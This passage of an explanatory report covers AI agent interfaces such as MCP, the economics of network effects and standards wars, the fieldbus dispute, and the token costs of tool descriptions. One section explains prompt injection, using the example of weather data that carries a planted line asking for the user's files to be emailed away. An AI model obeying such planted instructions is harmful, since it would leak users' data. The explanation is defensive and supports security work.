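# Open and proprietary interfaces for AI agents: fragmentation, security and oversight

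## What agent interfaces are and what it means for them to be open

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop that lets it take actions through software tools, such as searching a database, editing a file or sending an email. The model itself only produces text, so other software has to describe the available tools to it and carry out the actions it requests. The agent interface is the agreed format for these descriptions and requests.

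In November 2024 the AI company Anthropic published one such format, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and most large vendors have since adopted it. By July 2026 developers were downloading its main software libraries nearly half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol project (2026). MCP is an open interface because anyone may read its specification and build on it. With a proprietary interface, a single firm owns the specification or the right to use it. Some products use both kinds. Fragmentation occurs when several incompatible interfaces do the same job, and there are reasonable arguments both that it protects agents from attackers and that it exposes them.

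### One tool call from start to finish

A tool call involves the model and at least two other pieces of software. The host program runs the model, sends it information about tools and carries out its calls. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) calls this layer the "harness", and "scaffolding" is also a common term. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through MCP. When a programmer connects the code editor Visual Studio Code to the error-tracking service Sentry, for instance, the editor is the host program and Sentry runs the server.

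The weather tool that serves as the example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) shows the order of events:

1. The host program asks the server for its tools. The server returns a tool description for each, made up of a name (`get_weather`), a sentence on what the tool does, and a list of parameters in a machine-readable form. Here there is one required parameter, `location`, which takes a city name or zip code.
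2. The host program places the tool descriptions in the model's input, together with the user's question.
3. The model picks a tool and its arguments, and outputs a structured request for `get_weather` with the location "New York". Nothing has happened outside the model yet.
4. The host program reads that request, asks the user for approval if its makers have built in such a step, and sends the call to the server.
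5. The server looks up the weather and returns a short text: 72°F, partly cloudy.
6. The host program adds the text to the conversation and runs the model again. The model either answers the user or requests another tool, in which case the cycle repeats.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* says that the model "never runs anything on its own". The model receives only the tool's description and results, not its code.

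This sequence uses two formats. MCP governs the traffic between the host program and the server, while each vendor has its own conventions for the traffic between the host program and the model. Anthropic's models output a `tool_use` block and receive a `tool_result`, while the models in OpenAI's *Function calling* guide output a `function_call` and receive a `function_call_output`. OpenAI inserts the tool descriptions into the model's input in a syntax it trained the model on, and bills customers for the space they take up. The host program translates between the two formats, so even an agent that uses MCP for every tool still depends on a vendor's own format for part of each call.

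Much of the security trouble begins at the last step of the cycle, when a tool's result enters the model as text alongside the user's instructions. The model cannot reliably distinguish information from instructions. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by planting instructions in text the model reads, causing the model to follow them. For example, someone who can edit the weather data could add a line asking for the user's files to be sent to a certain email address. The model may then request the email tool, and that request looks like any other to the host program. Attackers can also hide instructions in tool descriptions, since the model reads those too.

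Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, attribute the weakness to a missing boundary between data and instructions. They say MCP has a partial boundary because the model calls defined operations with typed parameters. That seems right for what the model sends, but the text it gets back is still free-form. MCP's own safeguards depend on the host program. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, and that the host program show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. A host program can ignore both recommendations and still conform to the standard.

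### What the request contains

The Model Context Protocol project announced the July 2026 version with a short example, in which a program asks a server's `search` tool to look for otters. Taken apart, the request looks like this:

| Place | Field | Content |
|---|---|---|
| First line | Action and address | `POST /mcp` |
| Header | `MCP-Protocol-Version` | `2026-07-28` |
| Header | `Mcp-Method` | `tools/call` |
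| Header | `Mcp-Name` | `search` |
| Body | `jsonrpc` | `2.0` |
| Body | `id` | `1` |
| Body | `method` | `tools/call` |
| Body, inside `params` | `name` | `search` |
| Body, inside `params` | `arguments` | `q`, set to `otters` |
| Body, inside `params` | `_meta` | the sending program's name, `my-app`, and its version, `1.0` |

The first line and the headers belong to an ordinary web request, which carries the message in its body. `POST /mcp` sends the request to the server's MCP address, and the first header gives the version of the protocol, which MCP names by date. `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` give the operation (call a tool) and the tool (`search`). These two headers repeat information from the body, which lets a gateway, a checkpoint for an organisation's traffic, route or block the call without reading the body. Servers reject a request whose headers and body disagree, which stops a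 caller from naming a harmless tool in the headers and a dangerous one in the body.

In the body, `jsonrpc` identifies the general-purpose message format that MCP borrows, JSON-RPC 2.0. The `id` is a number that the server copies into its response so the caller can match the response to the request. `method` names the operation again, and `params` holds the tool's `name` and its `arguments`, here a single search term labelled `q`. That label comes from the tool's description, so a different search tool might use `query` instead. The last field, `_meta`, holds information about the request itself, here the name and version of the program that sent it.

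The otters request would fail as written. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires every request to also state the protocol version and the sender's capabilities inside `_meta`, and requires servers to reject any request that lacks them. The field that the example does include, which names the sender, is optional. The sender supplies the name, nobody verifies it, and the specification warns developers not to base security decisions on it. A log of this call would show that a program labelled "my-app" searched for otters. To learn whose program it was, an investigator would need the access credentials, which are sent separately.

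### Why developers wanted a shared protocol

David Soria Parra, one of MCP's two inventors at Anthropic, had grown tired of copying code between a chat program and a code editor. According to Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* (2025), he saw this as a familiar problem of multiplication and took the idea to a colleague, Justin Spahr-Summers. They modelled their solution on the Language Server Protocol, which had solved a similar problem for code editors and programming languages.

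If 5 agents each need to use 10 tools and there is no common format, developers have to write a separate connection for every pair, or 50 in total. With a common protocol, the makers of each agent and each tool implement it once, for a total of 15 implementations. In general, M agents and N tools require M × N connections without a protocol and M + N implementations with one. The gap widens quickly, and for 50 agents and 100 tools it is 5,000 against 150. But for one agent and 10 tools, the protocol requires 11 implementations, compared with 10 connections without it.

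The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the extra work a split would create. If the 5 agents divide between two protocols and every tool maker wants to reach all of them, the total becomes 5 + (2 × 10) = 25. That is still half of 50, but all of the extra work falls on the tool makers. These figures are upper bounds, since not every agent needs every tool, and they count all implementations equally, though in practice the effort varies.

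MCP has several alternatives. An agent can write its own requests to a service's web API, the interface that the service already offers to other software. It can type commands into a command line, if it runs on a machine that has one. When a task calls for it, the agent can load a skill, which is a folder of written instructions and sometimes scripts. Or it can use a tool built into one vendor's product, such as the web search that Anthropic runs on its own servers and that a developer only has to switch on.

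Anthropic's *Building agents that reach production systems with MCP* (2026) concedes that direct API calls work fine for one agent and one service, and expects mature services to offer an API, a command line and an MCP server together. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats the various agent standards more as layers of one stack than as competitors. This view is fair for skills, which mostly teach an agent how to use tools it already has, but less convincing for web APIs, command lines and MCP, which can all connect the same agent to the same service.

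### Four meanings of "open"

People use "open" for at least four properties, and an interface can have some without the others. The specification may be readable, so that anyone can learn how the interface works. The source code may be open, so that anyone can inspect, change and reuse the software that implements it. Governance may be shared, so that no single firm decides what the next version will contain. And outsiders may have permission to connect, without first asking the interface's owner. Three real cases come out differently:

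| Interface | Readable specification | Open source code | Shared governance | Permission to connect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP, since December 2025 | Yes | Yes, for the standard libraries | Yes | No central approval needed |
| Agent Skills, until October 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No central approval needed |
| ChatGPT Plugins, 2023–2024 | Yes | No | No | Only after OpenAI's review |

MCP has all four properties, although many of the host programs and servers that use it are closed products. Its governance passed from Anthropic to a foundation in December 2025. Agent Skills, a format for skills that Anthropic also created, shows how governance can lag behind the other properties. *Skills are infrastructure, and a new open-source artifact class*, from George Washington University's open source office (GWU OSPO), points out that Anthropic gave MCP to a body with a governing board and a published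 process, but only published Agent Skills. The format's text and tools were then already free for anyone to use, and a few dozen products had adopted it. In October the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) added Agent Skills to its projects, so the format now matches MCP on governance.

ChatGPT Plugins were OpenAI's early way of connecting its chatbot to outside services. Each plugin described itself in OpenAPI, a public format, so what it could do was not secret. But OpenAI decided which plugins to admit, after automated and human checks, and it shut the whole system down in April 2024. Li and colleagues rate Plugins as better protected than MCP or Agent Skills on nearly every security property they compare, because a plugin could perform only the operations it had declared, its code ran on the provider's servers rather than the user's computer, and somebody reviewed it before publication. None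 of these protections depended on hiding the design. When someone credits a "closed" system with better security, they may mean that its specification is secret or that its operator controls what is admitted, and it helps to know which.

A vendor can also favour its own interface without closing it. For a few common tasks, including running shell commands and editing files, Anthropic publishes the tool descriptions and lets the customer's own software run the tools. But it has trained its Claude models on thousands of successful runs with exactly those descriptions, and it says Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing. Competitors can copy the descriptions, but they don't get the training that Anthropic built around them.

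### Where an interface can split

Agent interfaces can become incompatible at four levels. At three of them, every vendor involved can truthfully claim that its product supports the same standard, so fragmentation can occur without any vendor leaving that standard.

The most obvious incompatibility is in message format. The `tool_use` and `function_call` conventions differ in this way, and so can two versions of the same protocol. Under the November 2025 version of MCP, a program opened a session with a server and attached the session ID to every later request. The July 2026 version removed both the opening exchange and the ID (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). Software that supports only the old version cannot communicate with software that supports only the new one. To reduce this problem, a server that receives a request in a version it doesn't support returns a list of those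 it accepts, and the program can try again with one they share.

Optional extensions cause a less visible kind of fragmentation. MCP now has an official process for them, and its official extensions include MCP Apps, which lets a tool return an interactive chart or form, and Tasks, which handles long-running work. Each side declares which extensions it supports, and vendors may define their own, so two products can agree on the core of MCP and still lack a feature that a customer needs. Agent Skills leaves even more room for variation. In *Agent Skills* (2025), which introduced the format to his readers, the developer Simon Willison called its specification "deliciously tiny" and "quite heavily under-specified", and noted a field in which each host program can store its own properties.

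Host programs can also treat identical material differently. Li and colleagues report that the same skill file runs in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the machine, when a developer uses it through Anthropic's API, but runs with the user's full privileges in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code has since added isolation modes. Smaller differences are common. According to Anthropic, in April 2026 Claude Code let servers ask the user to complete a step in a web browser, while other host programs were still adding support for this.

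Finally, agents that use the same protocol can still have different access rights. An MCP server may show each caller only the tools that its credentials permit, which is sensible security practice. One agent may therefore see ten tools and another only two, even though both use identical MCP on the same server. A firm could use access rights to keep out a competitor's agents without changing the format.

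The options for fixing a split depend on the level at which it occurs. A converter, software that translates between two incompatible interfaces, can often bridge a difference in message format, but it cannot supply a credential that the server's owner refuses to issue. Splits in access are also the hardest to notice from outside, because the specification is the same for everyone.

### Two rival arguments about security

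The case for fragmentation as a protection runs as follows.

1. Attackers reach an agent through its attack surface, the set of entry points, channels and data through which they can affect it. An interface that admits any outsider has a larger attack surface than one that admits a few.
2. When most agents share one interface they form a monoculture, a population of systems that share a component and so share its flaws. One working attack then threatens most of them.
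3. An attack built for one interface fails against a different one, or needs costly rework.
4. Attackers can study an open specification at leisure, whereas they must first reconstruct a proprietary one.
5. Attackers have limited time and money, so a higher cost per target means fewer successful attacks.
6. Therefore fragmentation reduces the harm that attackers can do through agent interfaces.

The opposing case holds that fragmentation breeds obscurity and poor auditing.

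1. Every interface contains mistakes, and its designers overlook some that outsiders would find.
2. Outsiders can examine only what they are free to read and test, and owners of proprietary interfaces withhold some or all of it.
3. Few people have the skill to do this work. Each additional interface spreads them thinner, even when its specification is public.
4. Owners of an interface that nobody has checked come to rely on obscurity, that is, on attackers not knowing how it works. Determined attackers find out anyway, by watching traffic, taking the software apart or obtaining leaked documents.
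5. Overseers need an audit trail, a record of actions complete enough for someone else to reconstruct what an agent did and on whose authority. Private and incompatible records make one harder to assemble.
6. Therefore fragmentation leaves more flaws unrepaired and more of what agents do unexplained.

The arguments for and against fragmentation could both be correct. Roughly, the harm from flaws in agent interfaces grows with the number of exploitable flaws, the number of systems each flaw reaches, and the time until someone repairs it. The argument for fragmentation is mostly about how many systems a flaw reaches, while the argument against it is about how many flaws there are and how long they last. If both are correct, whether fragmentation reduces harm overall depends on the sizes of these effects, which neither set of premises provides.

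In both arguments, "fragmentation" also refers to two things, variety and secrecy, which can exist separately. Ten different interfaces with public specifications would provide variety without secrecy, although reviewers would still have ten designs to check. If everyone used a single proprietary interface, there would be secrecy but no variety. The claim that an attack on one interface fails against another depends only on variety, so it would hold just as well if every specification were public. Secrecy is the basis for the claim that attackers must first reconstruct a hidden design, which would apply equally to a single interface.

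## What the economics of network effects predicts

Both security arguments assume that interfaces split. Whether they do depends mostly on the choices of the vendors that build them. Economists have studied such choices since the 1980s, in products such as telephones, computers and video recorders, which become more valuable to each user as more people use them. This gain is called a network effect. It can be direct, as with a telephone, or indirect, as with a games console, which attracts more games when more people own one. Agent interfaces have the indirect kind. When more host programs support a protocol, more companies write servers for it, and every host program that supports it can then reach more tools.

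### Why a large firm may refuse compatibility

An early and influential model comes from Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*. It works as follows.

1. Each buyer takes one unit of one brand, or nothing. Buyers differ in how much they value the product itself, but they all place the same value, v(y), on a network of y users. That value rises with y and gradually flattens.
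2. Before buying, people form an expectation of how large each network will be.
3. Each firm decides how much to sell, treating those expectations and its rivals' sales as fixed. The products are identical apart from their networks, and production costs nothing.
4. The expectations have to come true. If buyers expect a network of 16 users, it ends up with 16.

If two firms' products are compatible, y is the number of customers they have together; otherwise, it is the number of the firm's own customers. A firm can charge A + v(y) − z, where A is the most that anyone would pay for the product without a network and z is the industry's total sales. Its profit equals the square of its own sales.

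Suppose there are two firms, A is 10 and v(y) is 5.5√y. If the products are incompatible and everyone expects the leader to take the whole market, the leader sells 16 units at a price of 10 + 22 − 16 = 16 and earns 256. A rival with no expected users could charge only 10 + 0 − 16 = −6, so it stays out and the expectation comes true. The same formulas also allow two firms of equal size, if buyers expect that.

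| Situation | Leader's profit | Rival's profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompatible, buyers expect only the leader to survive | 256 | 0 | 128 |
| Incompatible, buyers expect two equal firms | 77 | 77 | 153 |
| Compatible | 156 | 156 | 313 |

In the model, two equal firms both double their profits by becoming compatible. A dominant leader's profit would fall by 100, even though the two firms together would earn more and buyers would gain a great deal. This loss is the model's main explanation for why some firms refuse compatibility. Firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose it, while small firms tend to want it.

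A common standard needs the consent of every firm that would use it, so the leader can veto it. The rival would gain 156 and the leader would lose only 100, so the rival could pay the leader to accept, but such payments are not always practical. The rival can build a converter without the leader's consent. It would spend up to 156 to do so, and the leader would spend up to 100 to stop it, perhaps in court. Katz and Shapiro mention that Honeywell wrote a program in the 1960s that let its mainframes run software made for IBM's.

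They also find that firms never adopt an industry-wide standard that leaves society worse off, as long as compatibility has only a one-off cost. The usual error is to adopt too few standards, because firms ignore most of what buyers would gain. The outcome for converters is less predictable. A small firm may build one that isn't worth its cost to society, because part of the firm's gain is business taken from the leader, which benefits nobody else.

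### How users get stuck with an old standard or rush to a new one

Users can also stay on a worse protocol even when no firm blocks the switch to a better one. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner studied this problem in papers from 1985 and 1986. For example, ten companies might use an old protocol that is worth 100 to each of them. A new one would be worth 120 to each if they all switched, but only 30 to a company that switched alone. Each company waits for the others, so none switches. Economists call this excess inertia.

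The opposite failure is excess momentum. New users choose the new protocol because they expect others to, tool makers follow them, and nobody supports the old protocol, which some companies still depend on. The new users have no reason to consider the harm to those companies. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) reports that outcomes in the 1986 model may depend on what users believe at the start.

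Inertia is easier to escape if users choose one after another. The tenth company will move if the other nine have, so the ninth can safely move if the first eight have, and so on back to the first. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, accept this argument for anyone who trusts such long chains of reasoning, but note that it doesn't guarantee a good result when users disagree about which standard is best. Early users then have too much influence, because later ones follow them.

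Farrell and Klemperer conclude that firms "probably seek incompatibility too often". A serious counterargument is that firms expecting to lock customers in later will compete hard for them now with low introductory prices, and may give up in advance everything they later gain. Competition can even be fiercer between incompatible products, because buyers choose the product they expect to win rather than the one that suits them. Farrell and Klemperer think competition seldom works this well. An established firm has little reason to offer a better deal if buyers favour it simply for its past market share. Newcomers have no existing users to attract buyers, and some of the early competition goes into marketing that doesn't benefit customers. Incompatibility can therefore be inefficient but profitable, especially for the dominant firm. The "probably" is fair because the conclusion is a judgement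 drawn from many models and cases, and nobody has counted how often firms choose incompatibility when compatibility would be more efficient.

### Four ways to reach compatibility

Farrell and Simcoe model a conflict between two vendors that each prefer their own technology. If both adopt the same technology, each gets C, and the vendor whose technology it is gets a bonus of D. If each uses its own, each gets B. As long as C is larger than B, a vendor does better by adopting its rival's technology than by using its own alone. If C is 10, B is 6 and D is 1, the vendors have little reason to disagree about which technology to adopt. If D is 8 instead, each has good reason to hold out and hope the other gives way, although both would still prefer giving way to using different technologies.

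Firms can settle which technology becomes the standard through a standards war, in which they race for early users and try to look like the likely winner. This is usually quick, but it strands people who bought the losing product, and cautious buyers may wait. For example, the announcement of DIVX, a rival disc format, temporarily slowed DVD sales. Economists disagree about how often markets pick the worse technology. The QWERTY keyboard is the standard example of a bad choice that stuck, but Liebowitz and Margolis dispute the evidence.

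Negotiation in a standards organisation leads to agreement more often than a standards war does, and it lets engineers compare designs on their merits. It is also slower, because a determined minority can delay a decision. Members sometimes break a deadlock by standardising only what they agree on and letting vendors add their own options. MCP's optional extensions do something similar.

A powerful firm, customer or government can also impose a standard. AT&T set the rules for connecting equipment to the American telephone network, and Wal-Mart helped settle which specification radio tags would use by committing to one. A single decision-maker can act fast, but will probably choose whatever standard suits it.

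The remaining option is to do without a single standard and connect the different systems through converters or multi-homing, which means supporting several systems at once. For example, most shops accept several brands of payment card, so it rarely matters to customers which brand they carry.

These paths often combine. Anthropic designed MCP on its own and later handed it to a foundation. According to Farrell and Simcoe, a leading firm might do this to reassure companies that hesitate to build on a platform whose owner could later raise the price of access or change the rules. Xerox researchers used a standards organisation to give away Ethernet, the networking technology now found in most offices.

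### How a converter changes the contest

Suppose that each tool an agent can reach is worth 1 to its user. A shared protocol that reaches 100 tools is then worth 100. A rival interface reaches only 10 of them, but its lower running costs are worth another 30 to the user, so its total is 40 and users prefer the shared protocol. If a converter then gives the rival's users 80% of the value of the other 90 tools, the rival's total rises to 10 + (0.8 × 90) + 30 = 112, and users prefer the rival.

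More generally, the rival wins if its saving is larger than 90 × (1 − q), where q is the share of the value that the converter preserves. The saving would have to exceed 90 without a converter, but only 18 with one that preserves 80% of the value. A large network therefore protects the shared protocol only to the extent that outsiders cannot reach that network.

Two of the assumptions are questionable. One is that every tool counts equally. An agent that needs only the 10 tools the rival already has would score 10 with the shared protocol and 40 with the rival, so its user would switch without any converter. The other is the converter's 80% figure, which is ambiguous. It could mean that 72 tools work perfectly and 18 don't work at all, in which case a user who needs only the 72 loses nothing. But if it means that each call succeeds four times in five, a task that takes three calls in a row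 succeeds only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Agents often chain calls, so an unreliable converter may be worth much less than its average success rate implies.

In a 1992 paper, Farrell and Saloner showed that the availability of converters can make the overall result worse. To see how, suppose the saving in the example is now 19, so that a user who switches scores 101 and gains 1. Half the users switch, while the rest can't get the saving because it comes with one vendor's models. Half the tool makers then follow the switchers and drop the shared protocol. The switchers now score 50 + 40 + 19 = 109. The others, who now need a converter too, score 50 + 40 = 90. The average is 99.5, slightly less than the 100 that everybody had at the start, even though each switch made sense to the person who made it.

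The 1992 paper also found that the sole supplier of one of the technologies may have an incentive to make conversion costly. Farrell and Simcoe give several examples of firms interfering with converters. In one, Atari built a converter that let its customers play games written for Nintendo's console, and Nintendo blocked it by asserting intellectual property based on an encryption chip in each game. A firm can also let a converter work badly, as can happen when one word processor opens a document created in a rival's. For agents, the nearest equivalent to Nintendo's chip is an access credential that a firm withholds.

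### If AI makes converters cheap

A language model can read two published specifications and write code that translates between them. If that brings the cost of a converter close to zero, the example above is no longer a special case, and vendors with a cheaper or better interface can leave the shared protocol without losing most of its tools. Katz and Shapiro considered the extreme case, in which converters cost almost nothing and newcomers face no other barriers. A large network then gives its owner no advantage, and the market becomes perfectly competitive. They also warn that firms that can't profit from a large network may not build one. That seems less worrying for agents than for telephones, since the companies that own the tools have their own reasons to let agents reach them.

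Converters also have to be maintained, however easy they are to write. Five incompatible interfaces need 20 one-way converters if each connects directly to every other, or 10 if they all translate to and from a common format. Whenever one interface changes, up to eight of the 20 need checking. MCP's July 2026 version removed the exchange that opened each session, which is the kind of change that breaks a converter. AI can do much of the repair work too, but someone has to notice the fault and take responsibility for the result.

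According to Farrell and Simcoe, those who benefit from a converter usually pay to develop it, or a third party does and charges them. Several parties could therefore maintain one. The rival interface's vendor has the strongest motive and probably the best engineers, but it depends on the goodwill of those who own tools on the other interface. An independent company could spread the cost over many customers, but it would see all their traffic. If users generated their own converters, they would not have to trust an outsider with their traffic, but there would be thousands of slightly different programs that hardly anyone had reviewed.

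Security is the part of building a converter that people are most likely to neglect. A converter reads every call that passes through it and may hold the credentials for every tool it serves. It must also carry over the safeguards on both sides. If one interface marks a tool as needing the user's approval and the other has no field for that, a converter can translate the call correctly but drop the approval requirement. A test that only checks whether the right answer comes back would miss these problems. Device drivers, the programs that translate between an operating system and hardware such as printers, are a similar layer. Farrell and Simcoe report a widespread belief that drivers are the most common cause of system failures.

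They also think that a common standard may work better than converters for heavily used interfaces, where speed and scale matter, even when nobody is trying to obstruct the converters. Cheap converters are therefore most likely to be used for the many tools that each agent calls only occasionally. Vendors might still support the popular tools directly.

### The fieldbus dispute

Factories went through a similar contest, which has run long enough to test the theory. A fieldbus is a digital network that connects sensors, motors and controllers. *Fieldbus technology in industrial automation* (Thomesse, 2005) reports that in the 1970s industrial suppliers had their own incompatible networks, and customers paid for expensive gateways and converters. General Motors tried to act as the dictator by starting a project to define one standard for its factories. Over the next few years, engineers in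 France, Denmark and Germany began separate fieldbus projects: FIP, P-Net and PROFIBUS.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets standards for electrical equipment, took up the question in 1985. At the end of 1986 the committees expected to have a standard by June 1989. But the contenders lobbied for requirements that matched their own designs. Automation World's *Fieldbus Wars, Ten Years Later* adds that some companies developed their own fieldbus because they thought a competitor was gaining an "unfair" advantage from its fieldbus.

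Experts eventually wrote a complete compromise for the part of the standard that governs how devices take turns and check messages. Thomesse reports that a minority just large enough to block it did so in the late 1990s. *Fieldbus ili bojno polje*, an article in the Serbian trade magazine Magazin Mehatronika, blames countries where PROFIBUS was dominant, though it dates the vote to 1996. If that is right, the side with the large installed base used its veto, which closely fits Katz and Shapiro's analysis.

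In June 1999 a senior IEC committee forced a compromise, which the PROFIBUS association welcomed (*Profibus commits to 'millennium fieldbus'*, 1999). It put the rival systems into the same standard, IEC 61158, which ended up with eight families that Thomesse calls "completely heterogeneous and incompatible". One of the eight was an earlier compromise that had been rejected. Felser and Sauter (2002), in *The fieldbus war*, count 18 systems in the standard, probably because they include variants within a family. The list has since grown, with two more protocol types in the IEC (2019) edition. Two products could both conform to the international standard and still be unable to communicate with each other.

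According to SA Instrumentation & Control (2015), Max Felser, a Swiss engineer who wrote about the dispute, concluded that the choice was now up to the market. The field has since narrowed, but no single protocol has won. The best figures come from HMS Networks, a Swedish company that estimates each protocol's share of newly installed nodes (devices or machines connected to a factory network). The three leading protocols all run on Ethernet. The 2023 figures below are from a summary in SA Instrumentation & Control, and the later ones are from Jansson (2026), *Industrial network market shares report 2026*.

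| Protocol | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROFINET | 18% | 27% | 30% |
| EtherNet/IP | 18% | 23% | 25% |
| EtherCAT | 12% | 17% | 20% |
| All three | 48% | 67% | 75% |

The 2026 column probably overstates the leaders' shares a little. The shares that HMS gives for individual Ethernet protocols add up to 86%, but it puts Ethernet as a whole at 79% of new nodes. The individual figures seem to leave out wireless devices, and with those included the three leaders would have about 70%. HMS also has a commercial interest, since it sells modules that connect devices to these networks, as Industry EMEA's *HMS Industrial Networks AB* shows. Even so, the direction is clear, and more than 25 years after the compromise there is still no single winner.

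Several conditions for a market to tip to one winner were missing. Farrell and Simcoe cite Thomas Eisenmann's prediction that a single leader will emerge where network effects are strong compared with the demand for variety, and where supporting several platforms and creating a new one are both costly.

Network effects in factories are fairly local. A machine has to communicate with the other machines in its plant, but it gains little if a plant on another continent uses the same protocol. The regional pattern fits this. EtherNet/IP dominates in North America, PROFINET and EtherCAT lead in Europe, and CC-Link IE keeps a strong position in Asia. In Katz and Shapiro's model, this means that v(y), the benefit a user gets from a network of size y, flattens early, so several networks can be large enough to provide most of that benefit.

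Thomesse attributes much of the diversity to suppliers, who developed their own solutions first and then pushed to have them standardised. He compared six fields of application and found their basic requirements very similar, although some needs differ. A chemical plant, for example, may need slow, robust wiring that is safe near flammable gas, while an assembly line needs fast, closely timed signals.

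Multi-homing also reduced the pressure to settle on one protocol. *The One Network* (Rezabek, 2008) describes a flow meter transmitter that supported DeviceNet, PROFIBUS DP, HART, Modbus and a wireless link. Once instrument makers support several protocols, a customer can buy from most of them without caring which protocol wins.

The arrival of Ethernet then reopened the contest. Felser and Sauter had warned in 2002 that it might cause a similar situation, and by 2005 a companion standard had nine different Ethernet-based proposals for real-time networking. An existing lead helped only moderately. In 2006, according to Control Global, PROFIBUS had 15.4 million nodes by its backers' count, and EtherNet/IP had 1 million. In 2026 PROFIBUS accounts for 4% of new nodes, against 25% for EtherNet/IP. The organisation behind PROFIBUS kept first place, but it needed a new protocol, PROFINET, to do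 so.

The case supports the theory's account of why firms block a common standard. It is weaker evidence for the theory's predictions about market shares, because almost any outcome would have been consistent with Katz and Shapiro's model. The model allows monopoly, equal shares and unequal shares, sometimes with the same parameter values.

### Which assumptions hold for agent interfaces

| Assumption | Does it hold? | Reason |
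|---|---|---|
| Value rises with the number of users | Yes, up to a point | More host programs attract more tools, but most agents need only some of them |
| Every user values the network equally | No | A coding agent can do much of its work from a command line, while an office assistant may need dozens of services |
| Each user picks one network | Mostly no | One host program can support several interfaces, at the price of extra work |
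| Expectations affect the outcome | Yes | Tool makers have to choose a protocol before they know how many agents will use it |
| Past investment holds users in place | Less than in factories | Developers can replace an interface with a software update, though a vendor that has trained its models on one format has more to lose |
| Compatibility has only a one-off cost | No | Tool descriptions take up space in the model's input, which the customer pays for on every run |

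Under Eisenmann's conditions, agent interfaces look poorly suited to a lasting monopoly, because a new interface takes little effort to design, host programs can support more than one, and agents differ in what they need. The market still may not split, since the low effort involved also makes it easy to keep supporting the shared protocol alongside a private one. That would leave the market with a common core and several additions.

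The economic models also leave out what AI vendors sell. In Katz and Shapiro's model, the network is the only difference between products. An AI vendor sells access to a model, and tools are complements that make the model worth more. Farrell and Simcoe observe that firms prefer to standardise what complements their own technology and to stay different where they have an edge. By that logic, even a dominant AI vendor has reason to support an open protocol for outside tools while keeping its own format for the traffic between the host program and the model. This is roughly the current arrangement. A vendor has less reason to support the open protocol if independent tools also strengthen a competitor's platform, or if it starts to sell tools of its own.

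The last row of the table matters most for the predictions, because Katz and Shapiro's favourable verdict on common standards depends on the cost of compatibility being one-off. They find that if compatibility instead makes every unit more expensive to supply, and the extra cost is large compared with the network effect, the industry sells less under a common standard than without one and buyers are worse off. Firms may then standardise too much. The case for a shared agent protocol therefore depends on how many tokens, the units of text in which vendors bill model use, it adds to each task.

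## What experiments show about the cost of a shared protocol

A language model keeps nothing between requests, so at every turn the host program has to resend the tool descriptions, the user's task, and all the calls and results so far. Any text that a protocol adds is therefore sent repeatedly and adds to the cost each time.

### Where the tokens go

Suppose an agent's tool descriptions come to 10,000 tokens and a task takes 20 turns. The descriptions alone account for 10,000 × 20 = 200,000 input tokens, even if the agent calls only two of the tools. At $3 per million tokens, that costs 60 cents.

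Many providers charge less for text that they have just processed, a discount known as prompt caching. If repeated text is 90% cheaper, the provider charges full price for the 10,000 tokens in the first turn and the equivalent of 1,000 tokens for each of the other 19. The total is the price of 29,000 full-price tokens, or about 9 cents. If the provider also charges 25% extra to store the text, the total rises to the equivalent of 31,500 tokens.

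Each turn also resends the calls and results from all earlier turns. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens of them, the second turn resends 1,000 tokens, the third 2,000 and the twentieth 19,000, for a total of 190,000. Doubling the number of turns therefore doubles the tokens used for tool descriptions but roughly quadruples those used for resending calls and results.

| Input tokens | 20 turns | 20 turns, as billed with caching | 40 turns | 40 turns, as billed with caching |
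|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 200,000 | 29,000 | 400,000 | 49,000 |
| Calls and results | 190,000 | 36,100 | 780,000 | 113,100 |

Agents that work through a command line also accumulate results, so the case against MCP rests mainly on the first row. Estimates of that row can overstate the bill if they leave out caching. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) calculates that 120 tool definitions of 395 tokens each, resent over 30 turns, add up to 1.42 million tokens. If caching cut the price of repeated tokens by 90%, the bill would be the same as for about 185,000 tokens at full price.

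The discount is widely used. In *MKA* (2026), a November benchmark of agents on professional tasks, 93.7% to 97.7% of input tokens came from a cache.

The total size of the tool descriptions depends on who wrote them as well as on how many tools there are. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* lists a Sentry server with 5 tools, whose descriptions take up about 3,000 tokens, and a Slack server with 11 tools, whose descriptions take up about 21,000. In its own work, Anthropic saw descriptions reach 134,000 tokens before it began to trim them.

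The first systematic measurements date from May 2025, six months after MCP appeared. In *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents*, Ding, Zhu and Liu (2025) logged 820 tasks in Cline, an open-source coding agent. Input length grew roughly in line with the number of tools switched on, which both Cline and the code editor Cursor capped at 40. The ratio of output to input was also 2 to 30 times lower than in general traffic on OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many models.

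That last figure is weaker evidence about MCP than it looks. Requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet were slightly shorter in the MCP tests (27,268 tokens) than in general traffic (28,918), and the ratio fell because the model's answers were shorter. For some other models, the MCP requests were much longer. The measurements fairly reflect how host programs worked in early 2025, when they usually sent every tool description with every request.

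### One task in seven host programs

In theory, a command line should be cheaper than MCP because the host program only has to describe one tool, the shell, and the model already knows programs such as `git` from its training. Practitioners' estimates of MCP's extra cost ranged from roughly 3 to 35 times, but each used a different host program and workload, and none included enough detail to reproduce.

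Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, set out to measure the difference properly. In August 2026 they gave agents the same six steps to carry out in a private repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code:

1. Find a particular open issue.
2. Create a branch, a separate copy of the code to work on.
3. Edit one file there, using a ready-made patch that came with the task.
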